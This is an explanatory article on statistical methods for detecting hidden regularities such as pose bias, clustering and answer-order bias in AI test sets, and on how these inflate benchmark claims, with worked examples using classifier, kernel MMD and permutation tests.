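# Statistical Tests for Hidden Regularities in AI Test Sets

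## What is a hidden regularity, and how does it inflate a claim?

A test set is a collection of items, such as photographs, questions or requests, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. They give the system every item, mark each output and report the share of correct outputs as a score. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed scoring rule that many groups use to compare systems. If a model names the object in 96 of 100 photographs, the result matters mainly because people expect the model to do about as well on photographs outside the set. A hidden regularity is structure in the test set that nobody noticed and that breaks an assumption behind the claim drawn from the score. For example, every object might stand the same way up, or one person might have written half the questions from a single template. Such a regularity can make the claim wrong even when every item is sound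 and every output is marked correctly.

### The test set as a sample

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score then estimates the model's average over that population. If a model scores s on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true average) is √(s(1 − s)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For 96 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is about 2 percentage points and the interval is about 92% to 100%.

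*New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which a single score often fails to separate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is performance across all similar questions, and it needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

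Most benchmarks do not draw their items at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 7.0% chose their items purely by random sampling, and 17.1% did so at least partly. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Validity theory, which grew up around psychological and educational testing, is the study of what must hold before a score supports a given conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to machine learning. For a generalization claim, the step from a score to expected performance on new items of the same kind, they give three sufficient conditions:

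- The test data are independent of the model, so that, for instance, nobody trained the model on them.
- The items are independent draws from one fixed distribution (statisticians abbreviate this to i.i.d.).
- There are enough items for the average to settle down.

Weaker versions are sometimes enough, but bolder claims need more. Extending a score to other benchmarks requires performance to hold up across related problems and data, and extending it to a whole task, such as "image classification", requires the data to represent that task. Their case study is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The results therefore supported claims about which model is better but not claims about how often each one errs.

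A regularity is harmful only relative to a claim. A hundred upright mugs may be a good sample of upright mugs, but they are a poor basis for a claim about mugs at any angle. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes the general point with legal questions. The same correct answers fit both "general legal reasoning" and "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources", and these descriptions lead to different predictions only for cases outside the test. Adding more questions written under the same narrow rule may therefore not help distinguish them.

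### Four assumptions behind the score

People who read a score as evidence of robustness or general skill usually lean on four assumptions, stated or not.

One common assumption is that all versions of an item are equally likely, or p(x) = p(gx), where x is an item, g is a transformation such as a quarter turn, and p is probability in the data. This assumption matters most for claims of invariance, meaning that a model's output stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as rotation or rewording. The versions of an item that such changes can produce form its orbit. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) contrast baseballs, which appear in photographs at any angle, with coffee mugs, which mostly appear with the handle at the side. They call unequal likelihood within an orbit pose bias, and measure it by training a classifier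 to tell original items from randomly transformed ones. In the extreme case, a dataset shows its objects only in a single orientation, called a canonical pose.

Test items are not always independent. Ten questions about one passage are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. A group of items that share a passage, template, source or intent is called a cluster.

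In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and found a recurring worry that surface features reveal the answer. In a typical case, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, but the wording of the second sentence alone gives away the label, so the model can score well without reading the first.

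A claim about how a model will perform in use assumes that the test items resemble those it will meet there. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on the AIME would not predict success with large numbers. The average also overstates how broadly a model is competent if one topic dominates the test and the model happens to be good at it. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) thinned out over-represented topics in a range of benchmarks. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, shifted substantially, while accuracy on the reading test BoolQ stayed fairly stable.

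### A biased score and a false precision

When one of these assumptions fails, the score can be biased, which means it is wrong on average for the claim at hand. Its confidence interval can also be too narrow, whether or not the score is biased.

A biased test set can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model recognises a mug only when the mug is within 45 degrees of upright, and the test set has 95 upright mugs and 5 turned to a random angle in the plane of the picture. The model gets all 95 upright mugs right. It can handle 90 of the 360 degrees, so it has a one-in-four chance on each rotated mug and gets 1.25 of the five right on average. Its expected score is 96.25%, but it would be 25% if every mug were turned to a uniformly random angle.

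The confidence interval runs from about 92% to 100%, so it doesn't reveal that accuracy on rotated mugs is only 25%. Collecting 10,000 mugs in the same way would narrow the interval to less than half a point on either side of 96%, but it would estimate the wrong quantity very precisely. Only the five rotated mugs provide evidence about rotation, and they are too few to measure its effect reliably. An analyst who scored them separately would see accuracy of 40% or more in over a third of such test sets, even though the true figure is 25%.

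A variation on the example shows false precision. This time the 100 photographs show only ten different mugs, ten photographs of each, and the model gets either all ten photographs of a mug right or all ten wrong. It scores 80%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 4 points and an interval from 72% to 88%. But only ten of the results are independent, and with n = 10 the standard error is 12.6 points. The interval then runs from about 55% to past 100%, which is impossible and a sign that the formula is unreliable with so few results. If somebody picked the ten mugs at random, the score is unbiased but far less certain than it looks. The factor by which clustering raises the variance is called the design effect, and here it is 10.

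Clustering affects some benchmarks much more than others. Miller computed standard errors with and without allowing for clusters, using results from Anthropic's models. Allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in many languages, and by only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that an evaluated set often has only two to ten sources.

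Adding more items of the same kind solves neither problem. It narrows the interval around a biased score, and extra questions about the same passages add little information when the answers within a passage are correlated.

### Early work on dataset bias

Computer vision researchers found such regularities well before today's language models existed. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to name which of twelve datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. On cropped pictures of cars from five datasets it reached 61%, against 20% for guessing. The most distinctive images suggested a reason, since one dataset strongly favoured side views and another racing cars. Car classifiers averaged 53.4% on the dataset they had learned from and 27.5% on the others. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset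 Bias*, repeated the test with three huge web collections and a modern network, which reached 84.7% against 33.3% for guessing. Researchers disagree about what that result means. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, gave three such classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-made textures, each 100 pixels square, a size common in one of the collections. The classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that collection, so they had evidently learned traces of original image size, which survive resizing. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped images from the collections by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. That figure may understate the differences in content, since clustering picks out the largest groupings and collections can differ in smaller ways. A simple classifier trained on the same content features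 reached 67%, though those features may also contain some traces of image size.

### How a formal test works

Liu and He also ran a control. They split a single dataset into several pretend datasets and trained the network to tell them apart. This soon became intractable because the network could succeed only by memorising individual images. Formal tests also compare the real result with what would happen if the suspected structure were absent. The null hypothesis is the statement that this structure is absent. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is very often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A tester picks a threshold beforehand, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it.

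The classic illustration is the statistician Ronald Fisher's tea experiment, which *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) analyzes in detail. A woman claimed that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way, served all eight in random order and asked her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so if she could not taste the difference, she had a 1 in 70 (1.4%) chance of getting all four right and a 17 in 70 (24.3%) chance of getting at least three right.

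These figures show the trade-off between two kinds of error. A false alarm, or type I error, is rejecting a true null hypothesis, while a miss, or type II error, is failing to reject a false one. Accepting three correct cups as proof would detect more people with a real but imperfect ability, but it would also raise a false alarm for nearly a quarter of those with no ability.

Power is the probability that a test detects a departure of a given size from the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a test set shows mugs at every angle equally often. An auditor looks at three mugs chosen at random and rejects the hypothesis if all three stand within 45 degrees of upright. The false-alarm rate is ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1.6%. Against the test set with 95 upright mugs, the power is about 89%. Against a milder bias, in which half the mugs fall in that range, it is only 12.5%. The same calculation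 can also give the sample size needed for a chosen power. For example, the software library *evalci* (2026) has a function that finds how many items an evaluator needs to detect a given gap between two models with 80% power.

A permutation test extends Fisher's counting to data that nobody put in random order. It compares a statistic computed on the original data with its values after shuffling the data in ways that would not matter if the null hypothesis held. Shuffling is legitimate when the items are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability.

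In a small example, an auditor suspects that mugs from a shop catalogue stand straighter than mugs in users' own photographs. Four catalogue mugs tilt by 0, 2, 3 and 5 degrees, and four user mugs tilt by 4, 20, 35 and 60. Under the null hypothesis, the source makes no difference, and any four of the eight tilts were equally likely to be labelled "catalogue". As with the tea, there are 70 ways to choose the four. The real catalogue tilts add up to 10, and the only other choice with a sum that low is 0, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. Two of the 70 choices are at least as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

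That verdict holds only if the auditor named the direction in advance. If unusually tilted catalogue mugs would have been just as striking, the auditor must also count the two mirror-image arrangements, which raises the p-value to 4/70, or 0.057, above the threshold. A test with too few mugs has no power at the usual threshold, however large the difference. With three mugs from each source there are only 20 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, and with two from each source the smallest possible value is 1/6.

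Larger datasets have far too many arrangements to list, so analysts draw shuffles at random. If k of M random shuffles give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + M). *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves this formula valid under general conditions. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Hemerik and Goeman warn against using only "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of each group into the other, because this tends to produce far too many false alarms.

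Exchangeability is also weaker than independence (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Suppose a benchmark's author picks one template at random and writes all 100 questions from it. The questions can be exchangeable, so no shuffle of their order will look unusual, yet they provide little information about any other template. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the i.i.d. assumption "not directly testable", but a permutation test can expose particular violations of it if the auditor has thought of a grouping or transformation to test.

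## How can you test whether a dataset favours certain poses?

Tests for pose bias compare a dataset with a copy in which every object has been turned by a random amount. If the objects already faced every way equally often, the turning makes no difference. If most of the mugs stood upright, the copy has far fewer upright mugs. The tests vary in how they measure the difference and in what they guarantee.

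### Groups, orbits and the symmetrized distribution

The auditor first chooses a set of transformations to test. The mathematics works when the set forms a group. This means that doing any two of the transformations in a row has the same effect as a single one in the set, that the set includes leaving the item unchanged, and that each transformation can be undone by one in the set. Rotations of a picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, but rotations of at most 45 degrees do not, because two in a row can add up to 90.

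Under these four turns, the orbit of a mug photograph has four pictures in it. Under rotation by any angle, the orbit is infinite.

Now suppose someone picks an item at random from the source of the dataset and then applies a transformation picked uniformly from the group. The results follow the symmetrized distribution. It has the same mix of objects as the data, but every version within an orbit is equally likely. In symbols, if p(x) is the probability of item x and the group G has |G| members, the symmetrized distribution is

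p̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(gx), summed over every g in G.

For an infinite group, the sum becomes an integral. The group must be compact, meaning that it allows a uniform random draw. This rules out, for example, sliding an object any distance along an endless line.

A dataset favours no pose exactly when p and p̄ are the same. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) builds its tests on this fact because a single comparison of p and p̄ replaces a separate check of every transformation, which is impossible for an infinite group. Lawrence and colleagues point out that, of all the distributions that favour no pose, p̄ is the nearest to p by squared difference, so the distance between p and p̄ is a natural measure of pose bias. An auditor can estimate this distance without knowing a formula for either distribution, since the dataset is a sample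 from p and a randomly turned copy is a sample from p̄.

### The classifier test

Lawrence and colleagues measure the distance with a classifier:

1. Split the dataset into a training set and a test set.
2. Divide each of them at random into two equal halves.
3. In one half, apply a fresh random transformation to every item. Label these items "transformed" and the untouched ones "original".
4. Train a small neural network on the training set to predict the label.
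5. Report its accuracy on the test set.

If the data favour no pose, no network can do reliably better than 50%. The highest possible accuracy depends on the group. Take one object with r versions, and let θᵢ be the share of the data that shows version i. A classifier that sees version i has to weigh two explanations. The item could be an original, with weight θᵢ, or a transformed item, with weight 1/r. The best policy is to guess the heavier one, and the guess is then wrong with the smaller weight. Each label covers half the items, so the best possible accuracy is

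1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ).

For the four quarter turns, r is 4 and the formula gives these values:

| Shares of the four poses | Σ min(¼, θᵢ) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.725 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Even when every mug stands upright, the classifier can't reach 100%. A quarter of the random turns are by 0 degrees, so an eighth of all items are labelled "transformed" but look exactly like originals. In general, when m of the r versions share the data equally, the best accuracy is 1 − m/(2r). In the table, the classifier scores slightly lower on data with 70% of mugs upright than on data split evenly between two poses, so accuracy doesn't measure how dominant the main pose is.

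The best accuracy also equals ½ plus half the total variation distance between p and p̄, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the event "the mug is upright" has probability 0.7 under p and 0.25 under p̄. The gap is 0.45, so the best accuracy is again ½ + 0.45/2 = 0.725.

This assumes unlimited data and a perfect classifier. Apart from luck on the test set, a real network can't do better than a perfect one, so its accuracy tends to understate the bias. The size of the network mattered little where the bias was strong. On one collection of molecules, Lawrence and colleagues varied the network from 27,000 to 3.2 million parameters, and accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%.

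A weak network can miss a pose bias when the favoured pose is hard to determine. Lawrence and colleagues give an example with points on two interleaved spirals, where the transformation moves a point between an upper and a lower level. In one version, all the points of one spiral lie on the upper level and all the points of the other lie on the lower. Each point has only one allowed position, which is the most extreme pose bias possible, and a perfect classifier would score 75%. The network scored about 50%, because detecting that a point was on the wrong level required determining which spiral it belonged to, the hard problem the dataset was built around. When all the points lay on the same level, the network did reach 75%. A result near 50% therefore means that this network found no bias, but a more capable one might.

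Infinite groups have the opposite problem. Two fixed poses are a vanishingly small part of all possible rotations, so a good classifier can approach 100% accuracy whether the data show one pose or two. To separate these cases, Lawrence and colleagues rotate each item at random and train a network to predict the rotation, which it can do accurately only if each object has a single normal pose. The typical error was 13.5 degrees on whole molecules and 53.7 degrees on small fragments cut from them, so the fragments appear in a wider range of poses.

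Lawrence and colleagues report an accuracy, not a p-value, but an auditor can calculate a p-value from the number of correct guesses. If the data favour no pose, each guess on the test set is like a coin toss. With 200 test items, 113 or more correct guesses would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 1,000 items, the same threshold is 527. A bias too small to matter can therefore be statistically significant in a very large test set, so an auditor should report the accuracy alongside the p-value.

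### Maximum mean discrepancy and exact p-values

Chiu and Bloem-Reddy do without a trained classifier. Their test uses a kernel, which is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two items are. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a kernel in hand, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two datasets is

- the average similarity of two items from the first dataset,
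- plus the average similarity of two items from the second,
- minus twice the average similarity of one item from each.

If the datasets come from the same distribution, all three averages agree and the total is zero. The name comes from an equivalent definition. The kernel fixes a class of functions, and the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average values on the two datasets, taken over all functions in that class.

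For the mugs, a very simple kernel gives 1 to two mugs in the same pose and 0 otherwise. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, two mugs from the data match with probability 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. Two mugs from the symmetrized distribution match with probability 0.25, and so do one of each. The squared MMD is 0.52 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.27. If every mug is upright, it is 0.75. These numbers mean little by themselves, since another kernel would give others. The test has to establish whether a value is larger than chance would produce:

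1. Compute the MMD between the data and randomly transformed copies of the data. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy mostly used two copies and found that more added little.
2. Give every item its own random transformation, treat the result as if it were the real dataset, and compute the MMD again in the same way.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B such values, and count how many are at least as large as the real one. If k of them are, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B).

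This is the formula for random shuffles, with turns in place of shuffles. It is exact for a dataset of any size. If the objects are held fixed and the null hypothesis is true, each object's pose is a uniform draw from its orbit, and it remains one after a random turn. The B + 1 values from the real dataset and the B artificial ones are therefore exchangeable, so the real value is equally likely to hold any rank among them. With B = 199 and a threshold of 0.05, the test rejects when the real value is among the top ten of 200, which happens exactly 5% of the time under the null hypothesis. For other values of B, the rate can fall slightly below the threshold. Exactness also requires breaking ties at random, and ties are common when there are few poses.

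You can calculate the p-value for a tiny dataset by hand. Suppose four different mugs all stand upright, and the group is the four quarter turns. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways the mugs could face, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. All the mugs face the same way in four of these, so the p-value for that result is 4/256, or about 0.016.

A simpler approach is to run an ordinary two-sample test on the data and one rotated copy, without using the fact that one is a rotation of the other. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy compared the two approaches on simulated clouds of 200 points in four dimensions. Some clouds were centred on the point of rotation, so that no direction stood out, and others lay slightly to one side. Across 1,000 runs with a threshold of 0.05, their test wrongly flagged the centred clouds 5.0% of the time and detected the shifted ones 98.4% of the time. The rates for the ordinary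 test were 4.1% and 87.0%.

A poor kernel does not produce false alarms, but it can greatly reduce the test's power. For instance, a kernel that ignored handles would miss the bias in a dataset where every handle pointed right. Computing shortcuts can also reduce power. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items, so Chiu and Bloem-Reddy also tried an approximation based on a small random subset of the data. On one problem, it detected the bias in 12.2% of runs, while the full test detected it in all of them. Lawrence and colleagues used a classifier partly because a suitable kernel can be hard to choose. They note that Chiu and Bloem-Reddy do not provide a kernel for molecules that includes chemical information.

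### The worst transformation

Comparing the data with a randomly turned copy averages over all the transformations in the group, which could in principle dilute a bias that only a few of them reveal. Suppose half the mugs are upright and half are upside down. A half turn swaps the two halves, so the proportions stay the same and only the quarter turns reveal the bias. In a group with millions of transformations, those that reveal a bias might be much rarer.

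Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance*, therefore ask how far the worst transformation can move the data. They prove that finding this transformation is intractable in general. In the case they construct, each transformation reorders a set of cities and moves the data by the length of a tour that visits them in that order. Finding the worst transformation then means finding the longest tour, which is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a fast method that solves every case.

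Soleymani and colleagues' main theorem makes the search unnecessary for many purposes, because the worst distance is always between one and four times the average distance. The proof is short. Let Δ(g) be the distance between the data and the data transformed by g, and let w be the worst transformation.

- Two transformations in a row cannot move the data farther than the sum of their separate distances, and undoing a transformation covers the same distance as doing it.
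- For any g, doing gw and then undoing g amounts to doing w. So Δ(w) ≤ Δ(g) + Δ(gw), and at least one of g and gw moves the data at least half as far as w does.
- As g runs through the whole group, so does gw. At least half of all transformations must therefore move the data at least half the worst distance.
- The average is then at least ½ × ½ = ¼ of the worst.

A large bias cannot be confined to a few transformations, because the group structure spreads it over at least half of them. The worst distance is often less than four times the average. For the mugs that are half upright and half upside down, it is twice the average, because under the same-pose kernel the two quarter turns move the data by a distance of 1 and the other two members of the group do not move it. In an experiment with 2,000 points and 100 rotations, Soleymani and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.85.

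The theorem also covers the squared MMD that Chiu and Bloem-Reddy use, with different constants. The squared distance under the worst transformation is between 2 and 32 times their measure. The theorem requires that applying the same transformation to two datasets leaves the distance between them unchanged. A Gaussian kernel on coordinates meets this condition for rotations. A kernel that compares images through a neural network's features may not, since the network can respond differently to upright and tilted images. The theorem concerns true distances, so a test can still miss a bias if the dataset is too small.

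### A test on a generating set

Soleymani and colleagues also propose a test with no random turning. The auditor checks only a generating set, which is a small selection of transformations that can be combined, with reversals allowed, to produce every member of the group. This is enough because if every transformation in the set leaves the distribution unchanged, every combination of them does too. The quarter turn alone generates all four turns, but the half turn does not, and testing only the half turn would miss the upside-down mugs.

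The test estimates the squared MMD between the data and a copy of the data transformed by each member of the set. It rejects the null hypothesis if the largest estimate exceeds a threshold. For n items and a set S of transformations, the computing time grows as n²|S|. Every finite group G has a generating set with at most log₂|G| members. For example, nine swaps of neighbours generate all 3.6 million orderings of ten things.

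To keep the false-alarm rate at or below δ, the threshold is c₁√(128 ln(|S|/δ)/n), where c₁ is the largest similarity the kernel gives an item with itself (1 for a Gaussian kernel). Soleymani and colleagues describe their tests as the first for general groups that also limit the risk of a miss at a given sample size. If the worst transformation gives a squared MMD of at least 2ε, both error rates stay at or below δ when

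n ≥ 128 c₁² ℓ⁴ ln(|S|/δ)/ε².

Here ℓ is the largest number of steps needed to build any member of the group from the set. The formula includes ℓ to the fourth power, so a small generating set can require many more photographs. In the data with 70% of mugs upright, each real turn gives a squared MMD of 0.72 under the same-pose kernel, so ε is 0.36. With the quarter turn as the only generator, the half turn takes two steps, so ℓ is 2 and the formula gives about 47,000 photographs at δ = 0.05. If the auditor adds the half turn to the set, every member is one step away, so ℓ is 1 and the number drops to about 3,600.

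Both figures are far larger than the task needs, since the Monte Carlo test already gave a p-value of 0.016 for four upright mugs. The formula has to hold for every distribution and every suitable kernel, so it is best read as showing how the difficulty grows. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy's exchangeability argument works for any statistic, so an auditor who wants to use a generating set on a modest dataset could compute the same statistic and take its threshold from random turns, as they do. This combination of the two methods is a proposal and has not been published as a test.

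### Choosing among the tests

| | What it reports | What the auditor chooses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test (Lawrence and colleagues) | Accuracy from 50% up to a known ceiling | Group, classifier, training settings | Independent items, and enough of them to train on |
| Monte Carlo MMD test (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy) | An exact p-value | Group, kernel, number of random copies | Independent items, a group that allows uniform draws |
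| Generating-set test (Soleymani and colleagues) | A verdict with limits on both error rates, and the generator that moves the data most | Generating set, kernel, smallest bias of interest | Independent items, a bounded kernel that the transformations leave unchanged |

For photographs, the classifier test is usually the easiest to start with, because image networks are easier to find than good kernels. An auditor can also inspect the trained classifier to see which items revealed the pose. For a small dataset described by a few measurements, such as the tilt of each mug, the Monte Carlo test is better because it needs no training set and its false-alarm rate is exact. The generating-set test suits very large groups with short routes between their members.

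All three need the right group. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy show how much the choice affects the result, using simulated particle collisions in which no direction is special under the laws of physics. When they turned the two leading particles of each collision together, the test rejected 3.8% of the time, about the false-alarm rate. When they turned the two separately, it rejected every time, because separate turns don't preserve the angle between the particles. Both results are correct, but only turning the particles together tests the claim that no direction is special.

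Sometimes the auditor knows the kind of transformation but not its details. For example, objects might be mirror-symmetric about an unknown plane. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) estimates the plane from the data. The directions in which the data vary most and least narrow the search to a limited number of candidate planes.

Rotating a photograph of a mug also rotates the mug's surroundings. A classifier that separates original photographs from rotated ones may be using tables, shadows or the sky. Its success would then show that the photographs have a usual orientation, but not that the mugs do. To test the mugs themselves, the auditor needs cut-out objects or three-dimensional models. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees in software also blurs it slightly and leaves blank corners, which a classifier could detect. Quarter turns of square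 pictures avoid this. For other angles, the auditor can rotate the originals and then rotate them back, so that both sets have had similar processing.

These tests assume that the items are independent, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a dataset has ten photographs of each mug, and each mug stands at its own random angle in all ten. No angle is more common than another across mugs. But if each photograph is given a separate random turn to make the copy, the ten photographs of a mug no longer share an angle. The copy then differs from the original, and the Monte Carlo test gives a false positive. The classifier can also go wrong, by memorising a mug's angle in training and recognising it in the test set. An auditor who knows which photographs belong together can avoid both errors by giving all the photographs of a mug the same turn and keeping them on the same side of the training-test split.

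### Order and wording

These tests also work for transformations other than rotation. All the possible orders of a list form a group, so the tests can use shuffling instead. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy tested simulated lists of ten numbers. Their test rejected about 5% of the time, as it should, when the order of the numbers carried no information, and every time when some positions were more strongly related than others.

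Lawrence and colleagues applied the classifier test to text descriptions of crystals. Each text lists a crystal's atoms, and listing them in a different order describes the same crystal. Yet the researchers who made the texts had noticed that shuffling the atoms during training made a language model worse at generating crystals. Lawrence and colleagues trained a small language model to tell shuffled lists from unshuffled ones, and it was right 95% of the time, so the texts evidently followed a strong convention about which atoms come first.

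Multiple-choice questions have the same structure. Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, and the auditor can test whether the correct answer appears in each position equally often. As in the spiral example, a classifier could miss the bias, because if it sees only the question and its options, it would have to solve the question to notice that the correct answer always comes first. The auditor should therefore mark the correct option in the text that the classifier reads, or record its position and run the Monte Carlo test on that. The generating-set test is a poor fit because, although the three possible swaps of neighbouring options generate all 24 orders, some orders take six swaps to reach. If 70% of the correct answers came first, the test's formula would require more than five million questions. Separately testing each of the 23 reorderings that change the order would require about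 6,000.

The order of questions in a file needs slightly different treatment because there is only one order to examine. An ordinary permutation test works. Suppose a file has ten questions, and the five with the answer "yes" all come before the five with the answer "no". There are 252 ways to arrange five of each, and only two keep each kind together, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

Wording is harder to test, because paraphrases do not form a group. If a language model rewrites a question, no step reliably undoes the rewrite, and rewriting the result again may produce a sentence the model would never have written from the original. There is also no complete list of equivalent wordings to sample uniformly. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains why this matters for the p-value. A proof that such a test is valid relies on the group structure, which ensures that the auditor gets the same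 list of transformed datasets from any starting dataset on it, so the real dataset has no special place. With paraphrases, the list depends on the starting dataset, so that proof does not apply.

If the null hypothesis does not guarantee that transformed data have the same distribution as the real data, the p-value is no longer exact. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) discusses conditions under which the test is still approximately correct for large samples. The known examples are simple, such as tests of a mean or a median, and give little reason to expect the same for paraphrased questions.

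An auditor can still train a classifier to separate original questions from paraphrases, which is a valid two-sample test. But high accuracy may only mean that the language model and the benchmark's author write differently. It does not show that the author favoured one wording among several equally natural ones.

Some changes of wording form groups. If a benchmark uses names from a fixed list and every name fits every question, the ways of swapping those names form a group. Suppose an auditor also writes five templates that fit every question. Moving each question to the next template, and from the fifth back to the first, generates a group of five transformations, so each question has an orbit of five versions. The auditor can then calculate an exact p-value to test whether the benchmark uses the five templates equally often. The result applies only to those five templates.

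## What does pose bias do to claims of invariance?

Lawrence and colleagues ran the classifier test on several widely used datasets and found a strong pose bias in all of them. Most of these datasets hold molecules or three-dimensional shapes, and researchers use them to compare models that should treat an object the same whichever way it faces.

| Dataset | Contents | Transformation | Classifier accuracy |
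|---|---|---|---|
| OC20 | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 3D rotation | 99.3% |
| QM9 | 133,000 small organic molecules | 3D rotation | 98.3% |
| rMD17, aspirin | Snapshots of a simulated molecule | 3D rotation | 97.9% |
| Crystals as text | Lists of atoms for a language model | Reordering | 95% |
| ModelNet40 | 12,311 computer models of everyday objects | 3D rotation | 93.9% (92.5% and 96.6% in other runs) |
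| QM7b | 7,211 small organic molecules | 3D rotation | 89.7% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Quarter turns | 86.9% |
| rMD17, ethanol | Snapshots of a simulated molecule | 3D rotation | 79.8% |

MNIST is near the bottom of the table, but its bias is close to the maximum, because the highest possible accuracy is 87.5% for quarter turns and close to 100% for three-dimensional rotations. As a check, Lawrence and colleagues randomly rotated every QM9 molecule and reran the test. Accuracy fell to 50.0%, so the classifier had been responding to pose.

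The alignment often came from software or data preparation. CORINA, the commercial program that generated the molecular structures in QM9, has options that align molecules by default. Most recent work on ModelNet40 uses a version that other researchers had already aligned. In OC20, the catalyst surfaces probably all lie in the same plane of the coordinate system. For QM7b and rMD17, Lawrence and colleagues could only suggest causes, such as a preparation step that arranges the atoms or the starting position of the simulation. They call such conventions user-defined and contrast them with inherent alignment, where the orientation carries meaning, as when it distinguishes a 6 from a 9.

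### Accuracy on rotated items

Lawrence and colleagues then trained networks with and without augmentation, which randomly transforms the training items, and tested each on the original test items and on randomly rotated ones.

| | Original test items | Turned test items |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no augmentation | 98.8% | 40.7% |
| MNIST, augmentation | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| ModelNet40, no augmentation | 78.1% | 16.9% |
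| ModelNet40, augmentation | 62.0% | 62.4% |

The 40.7% accuracy on MNIST overstates how well the network handles rotated digits, because turning each digit by a random number of quarter turns leaves it upright a quarter of the time. If the network got 98.8% of the upright digits right, it got only about 21% of the others right, and guessing would give about 10%. Accuracy fell less for digits such as 0 and 8, which look much the same upside down, than for 6 and 9. On ModelNet40, the accuracy of a second type of network fell even further, from 84.5% to 7.9%.

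On the original test items, the network without augmentation leads by about 1 point on MNIST and 16 points on ModelNet40. Someone who saw only those results would prefer it, even though it fails when the objects are rotated.

QM9's pose bias is just as strong, but augmentation did no such harm there. One task was to predict the size of a molecule's dipole moment, which reflects how unevenly its electric charge is distributed. Without augmentation, the average error was 0.275 debye on the original molecules and 0.471 on rotated ones. Augmentation reduced the error on the original molecules to 0.245.

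### When pose predicts the label

Lawrence and colleagues suspected that augmentation hurts when pose helps to predict the label. Suppose a dataset shows every mug standing and every spoon lying flat. A network can then tell mugs from spoons by pose alone, and random turning destroys that clue. To measure how much pose reveals, they:

1. Pass each item through a small untrained network whose output turns with the item, so the output records the item's orientation.
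2. Train a second network to predict the label from that orientation alone.
3. Repeat the process with randomly turned items, and compute how many times worse the predictions become.

A ratio of 1 means that pose carries no information about the label. On ModelNet40, the second network correctly predicted the object's category from its pose 12.5% of the time, against 8.9% after random turning, a ratio of 1.41. For three properties of QM9 molecules, the ratios were between 1.02 and 1.05. As a test case, Lawrence and colleagues turned every QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along the same axis, which raised the ratio for predicting the dipole from 1.03 to 3.54.

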